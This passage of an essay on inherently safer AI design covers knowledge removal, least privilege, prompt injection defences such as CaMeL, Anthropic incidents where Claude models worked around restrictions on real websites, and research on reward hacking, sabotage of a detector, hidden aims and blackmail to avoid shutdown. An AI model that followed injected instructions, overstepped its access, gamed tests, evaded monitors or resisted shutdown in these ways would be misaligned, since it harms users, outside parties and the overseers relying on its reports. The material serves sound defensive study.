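Knowledge localization is a different approach to the labelling problem, in which the developer lets the model read the sensitive text, steers what it learns from that text into a small part of the network, and then deletes that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) on biology in the English Wikipedia.

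Their model had 254 million weights. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 other processing units. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part could change. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles in the usual way. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

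This method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did while retaining the same level of other knowledge. It also did better than a strict filter that dropped every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It needed about 5 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. From this text, the network outside the reserved part learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of that amount. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

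Anthropic and the research company AE Studio later extended the idea to several subjects at once. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method that gives a model a separate removable module for each subject. The researchers made modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

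Deleting a GRAM module worked about as well as never training the model on that module's subject, and general performance did not suffer. This held for the largest model tested, which had 5 billion weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

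Ordinary filtering removes virology knowledge that virologists need and everyone else can do without. A developer using GRAM could delete the virology module for the public but keep it for a vetted laboratory, so virologists would lose much less.

### Unlearning

Filtering and localization require a developer to decide, before an expensive training run, what to remove. Unlearning starts with a finished model and trains it further so that it loses selected knowledge or skills.

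Li and colleagues introduced RMU, a widely used method, together with WMDP in 2024. The developer prepares one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. When the model reads a text from the first set, training pushes its internal activity toward a random pattern, so that the later layers receive little usable information. When it reads a text from the second set, training keeps the activity close to what it was before. A related method, circuit breaking, turns the activity for unwanted texts away from its original direction.

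These methods seem to work well at first. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the harder version. But knowledge removed this way can sometimes be restored, and much more easily than a model can be taught something it never knew. O'Brien and colleagues found that this could happen even by accident, when someone trained the model further for an unrelated purpose. Shilov and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, also found RMU much less durable than their own methods.

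The likely reason is that unlearning disrupts the model's use of the knowledge but leaves much of the knowledge in place. This is closer to locking the valve on a chemical tank than to emptying the tank. Researchers may find a better method, but so far a low test score after unlearning is poor evidence that the hazard is gone.

Another objection would apply even if unlearning worked perfectly. Barez, Fu and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) that a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. To write a phishing email, for example, a model needs to know how banks address their customers, how people react to an urgent deadline and how to lay out a web page. None of this knowledge is dangerous, and honest customers want all of it. It would remain in the model if a developer removed every text about phishing, and removing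 it as well would ruin the model for ordinary office work.

The argument is strongest for tasks like phishing, where the pieces are common and easy to combine, and weaker for tasks that depend on an obscure fact a model could not easily work out. WMDP tests whether a model knows certain facts, not whether it can carry out a project, so it cannot be used to determine which kind of task building a real weapon would be.

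### Rare knowledge and general skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked so well for biology because scientific facts are precise and appear in only a small part of the training data, so a developer can remove the facts by removing that part. More broadly, rare knowledge may be easier than general skill to remove without making a model less useful. At first sight, the experiments support this. Small models lost sensitive biology knowledge with almost no loss of usefulness, while Opus 5 became far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had left security tasks out of training for both.

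But the experiments don't settle it, because they differ in several other ways, any of which might explain the result. The biology models had at most a few billion weights, were trained on little of the relevant text, and were tested on knowledge. The Opus models are much larger, were probably trained on a great deal of text about security, and were tested on breaking into software.

GRAM comes closest to a fair comparison because it removed virology and cybersecurity from the same model by the same method. Both removals worked about as well as filtering, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis. However, GRAM measured how well the model predicted text about security, not whether it could carry out an attack. A model that predicts such text badly might still program well enough to work out an exploit from the code it is given. Filtering security text from the training data of a model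 as capable as Opus 5 and then counting its exploits would answer this, but nobody has yet published that experiment.

Medicine is a large field and Spanish is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world, so "rare" also seems to be the wrong word for what these researchers removed. They could separate both subjects because a filter could recognise most of the relevant text and the remaining text did not teach the same thing. A model will not learn the Spanish for "bridge" from English stories, however many it reads. Exploit-writing probably fails the second condition, because a model that has learned enough about how programs manage memory to repair a crash has also learned much of what it needs to turn the crash into an attack.

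The genome model Evo 2 shows that specialised knowledge can fail the second condition too. Its developers trained it on DNA rather than text, left out viruses that infect humans, and released it for anyone to download. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that some of the excluded knowledge persisted in the model and that some could return after its release. Viruses that infect humans share much of their biology with relatives that do not, so a model may be able to infer a good deal about the excluded viruses from those that remain.

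Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's abilities in this area are too modest and unreliable to weaponize easily. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. The filter had a weakness, but the resulting hazard was small.

Customers may want a capability even when a developer can remove it cleanly. Rathi and Radford succeeded in removing medical knowledge, but a hospital would not buy the resulting model. The best candidates for filtering are subjects that are easy to isolate and useful to few people, which may include detailed knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Computer security is a poor candidate because it is hard to isolate and programmers need it every day.

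### When the model can look it up

Filtering keeps facts out of a model but leaves its ability to use text it is given, so it does little when somebody supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. An AI model wrote the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

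Circuit breaking helped here. Models trained with it did badly on these questions even when given the answer, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. The combination still failed against some of the attacks they tried.

A model with web access can search for text that was filtered out of its training data, much as the model in Sharkey and colleagues' example looks for a calculator. Filtering may therefore hardly change what the model can do after a search, although it reduces what the model can do alone.

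How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so a model that only repeats what it finds adds little. A model that can read a hundred papers, notice which ones conflict and explain the result to a beginner helps more. Those are general skills that customers pay for. As models improve at them, a hazard that once depended on rare knowledge may come to depend on these skills instead, and filtering will then remove less of it.

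Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models become more capable, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. Rathi and Radford also think that very large models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that a filter misses, or from a handful of examples found in a search.

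Proponents of filtering would still remove dangerous knowledge from the training data even if a model could recover it. A model that already knows the answer can give it in a sentence, but one that lacks the knowledge has to look it up or work it out step by step. This leaves a longer record in which a monitoring system can detect what the user is trying to do.

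## Hazards from tools, permissions and access

A model with web access can look up facts that a developer filtered out of its training data, but web access is much easier to remove than knowledge. Many tasks don't need the web, so a company can disconnect the model for those tasks and lose nothing. Access that a task doesn't need is a process hazard, like the large store of MIC at Institute, because people could get the same work done without it.

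### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose of this rule, which they called least privilege, was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. For example, if a payroll program has read-only access to salaries, a bug in it may still print the wrong payslip, but it cannot change anyone's salary.

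Of the four ways to make a design inherently safer, least privilege is closest to "minimize". A company can give a program fewer permissions, or give it the same permissions for less time. For example, a program that needs a customer database for ten minutes a night can have access for only those ten minutes. This resembles DuPont's approach at La Porte, where the plant made MIC only as the next reaction needed it.

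Least privilege matters more for an AI agent than for a payroll program. The payroll program follows fixed instructions, so a permission it never uses does no harm unless there is a bug or an intruder. An agent chooses its next step as it works and may try any tool it can access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential, such as a password or access key, may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

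Software companies also tend to bundle permissions. Gmail, for example, has long had a permission that lets an outside program both move messages between folders and send new ones. A developer who wants a model only to move messages can write a small program that holds the Gmail credential and gives the model a single tool for moving a message to a folder, so the model can't use the program's permission to send messages.

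### An assistant that sorts email

Suppose someone wants an AI assistant to sort incoming email into folders for bills, family, work and newsletters. The table lists the permissions the assistant might receive, what the sorting would lose without each one, and the harm each one makes possible.

| Permission | What sorting loses without it | Harm that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | Nearly everything | The assistant sees private mail, and strangers can put text in front of it |
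| Move messages between folders | The sorting itself, leaving only suggestions | It can hide an urgent message |
| Read old messages | Some accuracy, because it cannot see how the owner filed similar mail | It can expose years of correspondence |
| Read the address book | A little accuracy in telling friends from strangers | It can expose other people's details |
| Open attachments | A few correct decisions, such as on a bill with no text in the message | It sees private documents and more text from strangers |
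| Open links | Almost nothing | It can pass private data to a website |
| Delete messages permanently | Nothing | The owner can lose mail for good |
| Send messages | Nothing | It can leak mail or write to people in the owner's name |
| Change account settings | Nothing | It can forward all future mail to a stranger |

The owner can refuse the last three permissions without making the sorting any worse, and refusing permission to open links would barely affect it. The separable share S is 1 for the hazard of an assistant sending fraudulent messages from the owner's account, even when the tolerable loss e is zero.

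The need for access to old messages, the address book and attachments is less clear, because each makes the sorting a little better. An owner who sets e at zero has to keep all three. A redesigned assistant could read the old mail once and draw up filing rules for the owner to check, after which the owner withdraws the permission. This would preserve most of the accuracy without giving the assistant constant access to years of mail.

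The assistant needs the first two permissions because its task is to read new mail and move it. A confused or manipulated assistant could file a bank's fraud warning under newsletters, and the owner might not see it for a week. No choice of permissions can prevent this if the assistant sorts the mail by itself. The owner could limit it to suggesting folders, but would then have to do part of the work.

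All of this depends on the task. If the owner also wants the assistant to answer email, it needs permission to send messages, and refusing that permission removes much of what the product does.

### Prompt injection

Anybody can send an email, so a stranger can write one that tells an AI assistant with access to a mailbox to search it for passwords and forward them. This is called prompt injection, which means placing hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, a web page or a document. The mailbox's owner may never notice the instructions, because an attacker can write them in white text on a white background.

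The attack works because the developer's rules, the owner's request and the stranger's email all reach the language model as one long sequence of tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025), explains that models cannot reliably decide how much weight to give an instruction based on where it came from. Training can make a model less likely to follow commands in an email, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

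A developer can add a classifier that looks for hostile instructions. Suppose it catches 99 percent of them, independently of one another, and an attacker sends 1,000 emails. The chance that it catches every one is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

An assistant that has no way of sending anything leaks nothing, however many of the emails get through.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

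An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the same agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that the attacker can use to send the data out (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft.

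PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated the whole sequence in Google's coding tool Antigravity. In the account Willison quotes, the attacker hides instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that looks like a guide to connecting two pieces of software. A programmer's AI agent reads the guide and follows the hidden text. It collects passwords and code from the programmer's files, then sends them to the attacker by opening a site the attacker controls in a browser. Reading guides, reading files and opening websites are all ordinary steps in programming.

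The permission to open links, listed in the table, also lets an agent send data. To open a page, a browser has to send the page's address to the computer that hosts it, and an agent can write a stolen password into that address. This is a good reason to refuse the permission to an assistant that only sorts mail.

Meta turned the same idea into a rule for developers. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

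- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, that summarises mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam message could make it forward the owner's inbox to an attacker. The developer can block this attack in any of three ways. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders. It could run somewhere without private data, such as a test environment. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after the owner approves the draft.

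The property to give up depends on the job. A web research assistant has to read strangers' pages and fill in forms, so Meta would run the assistant's browser without the user's saved logins and limit its access to private information. A coding agent inside a company has to access and change the company's systems, so Meta would let it read only material from known authors. For a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the customer's details, Meta would require the customer to confirm each booking and prevent the assistant from opening web addresses it had composed itself.

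An agent's configuration can also change partway through a job. Meta describes an agent that searches the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Hostile text from the internet may still be in the agent's memory, but the agent can't send out any internal data it reads.

The rule allows both inherent and procedural safeguards, but the inherent ones are stronger. An assistant with no tool for sending email cannot send any, while requiring the owner's approval works only if the owner reads each draft. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and it treats the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

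Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. The email sorter reads strangers' messages, sees private mail and moves messages between folders. If it can't send data out, it lacks Willison's third property, but Meta's rule, read literally, would still require someone to supervise it because moving a message changes something. That seems excessive for filing newsletters, since the owner can move a message back, but sensible for an assistant that deletes mail or pays bills.

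### CaMeL

Both rules ask the developer to give something up. Debenedetti and colleagues, a group from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, looked in 2025 for a way to keep all three properties and still block the attack. Their system, CaMeL, separates the decision about what to do from the reading of untrusted text. Take the request "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting", where the meeting notes contain the name of the document and Bob's address. CaMeL works as follows:

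1. A first model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The planner does not see the contents of the notes while this happens, so nothing in them can add a step.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, a second model reads the text. This model has no tools and can return only the kind of answer that the program requested, such as an email address.
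4. The software labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from that data inherits the labels.
5. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The first three steps protect the plan but not the data in it. An attacker who can edit the meeting notes can replace Bob's address with another one. The program would then run exactly as the planner wrote it but send the document to the wrong person. To prevent this, the labels record that the address came from notes that other people can edit, and the policy can forbid sending a confidential document to such an address without the user's approval.

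*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a later analysis of how companies could use CaMeL, compares it with sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of a computer. A sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing stolen data. CaMeL can distinguish that email from a legitimate one because it checks where the contents came from as well as which tool the agent is using. It also works with models that a company cannot retrain. One weakness, according to the analysis, is that the planner writes in a restricted form of Python that still has some features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

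Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for AI agents. An agent without CaMeL solved 84 percent of the tasks. With CaMeL it solved 77 percent, and the design guaranteed that hostile text could not make the agent break the security policies. The relative loss of usefulness is

(84 − 77) ÷ 84 ≈ 8 percent.

A company willing to lose 10 percent of its completed tasks could therefore have nearly all of this protection, but one that set e at 5 percent would need another design. The tradeoff at 10 percent is much better than S(e) = e, the baseline for merely weakening a product.

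The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write. It also does not ensure that the text is true. A hostile email can still make the second model return a false summary, and a user may believe the summary and act on it.

CaMeL also works better for some requests than others. The planner can write a program for sending Bob a document because the request already contains the steps. It can't do so for "Read my landlord's email and do whatever it asks", because the steps are in the email, which the planner has no access to. The user has asked the agent to follow instructions in someone else's text, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The agent can't be useful for that request without being open to outside instructions.

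### Real websites in Anthropic's tests

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but an agent can also misuse access when nobody is attacking it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions that Claude models had taken on real websites and servers, some of them belonging to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. The company sorted them into four categories:

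- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetched web pages.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university and that one of the databases, which Claude searched without paying, belonged to a state agency. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to a tendency to work around obstacles instead of stopping, but all of them also required access to a live website or server.

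The best-documented case is a false tip to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a killer. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic in October and called the delay unacceptable.

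Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, sign up for or log into accounts, type in personal details or make destructive submissions, but its instructions left out forms in general. A list of forbidden actions fails if its writer forgets one or the model disobeys. Least privilege instead allows only what the task needs. If Anthropic had let the browser submit forms only on sites it had chosen, the omission in the instructions would not have mattered.

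Meta's rule would not have prevented this, because an agent that reads strangers' pages and fills in forms but has no access to private data has only two of the three properties. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Protecting a user's secrets also does little for a stranger whose website the agent is using and who may not know about the test.

In another case, the access was unnecessary. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Claude agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after the practice versions of the website failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and says the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. If the agents had been unable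 to reach the live site, the tests would have failed, and Anthropic could have rerun them once the practice site was working.

Rijo points out that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many records it had searched or how often such behaviour occurred. The report therefore shows that these incidents happen, but it can't be used to calculate how likely they are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate, for a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual security safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Because this was a hacking exercise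 without the usual safeguards, the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time but no longer is.

### Access that nobody meant to give

Removing access works only if the access is really gone, and people can be mistaken about whether it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. In each test, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

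Finding such errors afterwards takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no further cases as severe. Testing the connection before each run would have taken much less work and would have caught the error before it affected anyone outside.

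*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has since added that looks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found other configuration errors that models had used, though none led to damage outside the test environment.

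After the October findings, Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the suspension will last until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

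The suspension replaces an active safeguard with an inherent one while it lasts. Anthropic made it temporary, which suggests that it has a drawback. Rijo notes that some tests deliberately connect Claude to the internet to grade it on real-world tasks. Many of these tests could use copies of websites instead, but a copy does not change overnight or behave in ways its maker did not foresee. A company that tests its models only on copies may miss some failures until customers encounter them.

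### When the task needs the access

So far, the hazards have mostly come from access that the task did not need. But people buy agents largely for what the agents can access. For example, an agent cannot arrange a meeting without opening a calendar, however intelligent it is.

Bowley argues in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how many uses the trifecta rules out. An agent that handles refunds for a shop, for example, needs all three parts: private data (customers' orders), untrusted content (their complaints) and a way to send data out (its replies). The shop can reduce the hazard by letting the agent see only the order in question, reply only to the address on that order and refund no more than the customer paid. A hostile complaint could then cost the shop one undeserved refund, but could not expose its whole customer list.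 The risk of a wrong refund remains with any agent that can grant refunds.

That design is possible because refunds follow a pattern. Suppose instead that a company asks an agent to find out why its website is slow and fix it. The cause might be in the code, the database, the network settings or an unpaid bill. Nobody can list the necessary permissions in advance, because most of the task is finding the cause. The agent may get stuck if the company grants only the permissions it expects the agent to need, but if it grants everything, most of the permissions will be unnecessary, and the company won't know which ones until the work is done.

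A company could look at past use instead. If an agent has 100 permissions and used 30 of them last month, withdrawing the other 70 would not have made any of last month's tasks fail. If one task in fifty next month needs one of the 70, the agent will fail on 2 percent of its tasks, so the company can make this change if e is at least 2 percent. How much this reduces the hazard depends on which permissions the company withdraws. A single permission to transfer money may be more dangerous than the other 99 together, and it may be among the 30 that the agent keeps.

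The list of permissions can also understate what an agent can reach, because an agent may obtain more access for itself, as Claude did in some of Anthropic's tests. A model that exploits a flaw in a server can then use that server, even if it was never given permission to. The list therefore becomes a less reliable guide to access as models become more capable, unless the barriers around them are strong enough to contain them.

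Another approach is to start with little access and let the agent ask for more. A person can judge each request, but Meta concedes that human approval is disruptive or ineffective for some of the most wanted uses, such as work that runs in the background. Meta is researching the use of a second AI system to judge requests, but such a system is an active safeguard that can itself make mistakes. Developers are already moving toward fewer interruptions. Willison notes that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, now runs by default in "auto mode" for several kinds of subscriber, proceeding without asking the user to approve each step.

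Asking for approval more often isn't always safer. An agent with very narrow permissions has to stop and ask often, just as Bayer's plant would have had to stop more often if it had stored less MIC. A person who has approved forty harmless requests in a morning may approve the forty-first without reading it.

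## Harmful tendencies that come from how a model is trained

Anthropic attributed most of its models' unintended actions on real websites to a tendency to work around obstacles. A developer can change such a tendency by training the model differently, which is the closest AI equivalent to changing a chemical route. Union Carbide made carbaryl both with MIC and without it. Similarly, two kinds of training might produce equally capable models, one of them more inclined to cheat, lie or sabotage. The harmful tendency would then be a process hazard, and removing it would not take away anything customers want.

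### Learning to cheat

In reinforcement learning, the check that decides a model's reward is rarely perfect. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts names, and the developer checks the program on ten lists. The model could write a program that recognises those lists and prints the expected answers, and it would earn the same reward as a program that really sorts. If the model happens to find this trick during training, the algorithm reinforces it just as it would reinforce real sorting. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in training through a shortcut the designers did not intend. They also use the term when a finished model cheats on its tasks.

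A model can cheat without thinking about rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that played a boat-racing game and sailed in circles collecting points. It had no concept of a reward and was only repeating behavior that had been rewarded before. Meinke contrasts this with reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may notice that it could fake a test, conclude that a grader would catch it, and do the work properly. A tester who counts only cheating would record this model as honest, although it might well cheat once it believed nobody was checking.

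*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case of right behaviour for the wrong reason. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the program learned to run to the right. Nobody could have distinguished this from learning to collect the coin until someone moved the coin.

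### From code tests to sabotage

Faking a code test is a nuisance to a programmer but hardly a danger to anyone else. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether it leads to anything worse in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025). They proceeded as follows:

1. They took a pretrained model and taught it some ways to cheat, either through invented documents that described the tricks or through hints in the prompt. One trick was to make a Python program quit early with the code that means "success", so that the testing software recorded a pass.
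2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training of Claude, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked.
3. During training they also tested the model on matters unrelated to passing code tests, such as whether it would help a malicious user or undermine research on AI safety.

The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on every test of other misbehaviour, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers that it should hide harmful aims behind a reassuring reply. They also had it work as a coding agent on the project's own software for detecting reward hacking. In 12 percent of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work so that the detector would catch less.

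The team had planted the knowledge of the tricks and picked tasks where they worked, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training. The planted documents might also have directly caused some of the other misbehaviour. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents which merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can raise or lower its cheating (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). But the other misbehaviour appeared when the model started to cheat, some time after it was trained on the documents, which suggests that the cheating was the main cause.

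A later Anthropic study supports the same conclusion. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) says the company found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) stresses that the company had trained such a model on purpose.

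### Changes to training that stopped the spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues first tried the usual remedy, reinforcement learning based on ratings of the model's answers in ordinary conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested it only by chatting would have thought the problem was solved. When the researchers made the safety training more varied, the model's behavior as an agent improved too.

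Preventing the cheating also prevented the rest. A developer can do this by repairing the faulty tests, which is an inherent solution, or by penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it. The penalty is the weaker of these. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives it creates when the monitor is imperfect. Say that finishing a task earns a reward R, that breaking a rule raises the chance of finishing by d, and that the monitor catches a violation with probability q and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule pays, on average, whenever

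d × R > q × P

If breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, and the penalty is twice the reward, the model gains by breaking it unless the monitor catches at least a quarter of violations. The model can also gain by learning to evade the monitor, so that it catches fewer violations. Baum concludes that more training of this kind can make a model less safe, and that a better monitor only prolongs the contest between the two.

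MacDiarmid and colleagues found that one remedy was to permit the cheating. In a technique they call inoculation prompting, they added a line to the training instructions telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Their explanation is that a model learns from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training it to cheat against its instructions therefore makes it more like such a person in general, but cheating with permission does not imply untrustworthiness, just as bluffing in a card game does not make someone a liar. Anthropic said it had begun to use the technique in training Claude.

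By this measure, developers can remove most of the wider misbehaviour by changing one sentence, without lowering the model's training scores. The separable share S would be at least 0.75 with a tolerable loss near zero. But those scores came from cheating, so they are a poor measure of usefulness, and a customer who wants working software still needs a model that does not fake its tests. Inoculation limits the damage from faulty tests a developer has missed, but it is not a substitute for repairing the ones the developer knows about.

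Cheating can also spread between models without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Tests of a single agent may therefore be a poor guide to how a team will behave. A company could hide rejected work from the other agents, but it would have to catch each cheat before another agent read it, and agents work in teams largely to build on one another's work.

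### Teaching a model why

Some harmful tendencies seem to come from gaps in safety training rather than from faulty rewards. In 2025 tests using fictional scenarios, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no practice at using tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it absorbed in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

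Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of extra training for Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three fictional scenarios that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses in which the model resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
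| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more text | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Showing the model the right action did little by itself, but adding reasons helped much more. Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on nearly thirty times as much text about situations like the test. In these conversations the user has the dilemma and the model has no tools, so the model could not have copied its answers from them. When the team skipped the last step of preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic wrote for it, the rate rose to 19 percent.

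The team also trained models on documents about those principles and stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of tests, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

That perfect record should be read with caution because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but no other released models, on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

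The comparison with a chemical route holds only if the improved model is as capable as before. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving the target model's general ability. The best methods reduced every failure significantly and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public tests already measure these failures, so the agents knew exactly what to improve.

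New failures keep appearing outside the tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who had worked on the blackmail scenarios, describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same when they trained on scenarios like the test, but Lindsey's warning suggests that training usually does not carry over as well as the advice conversations did.

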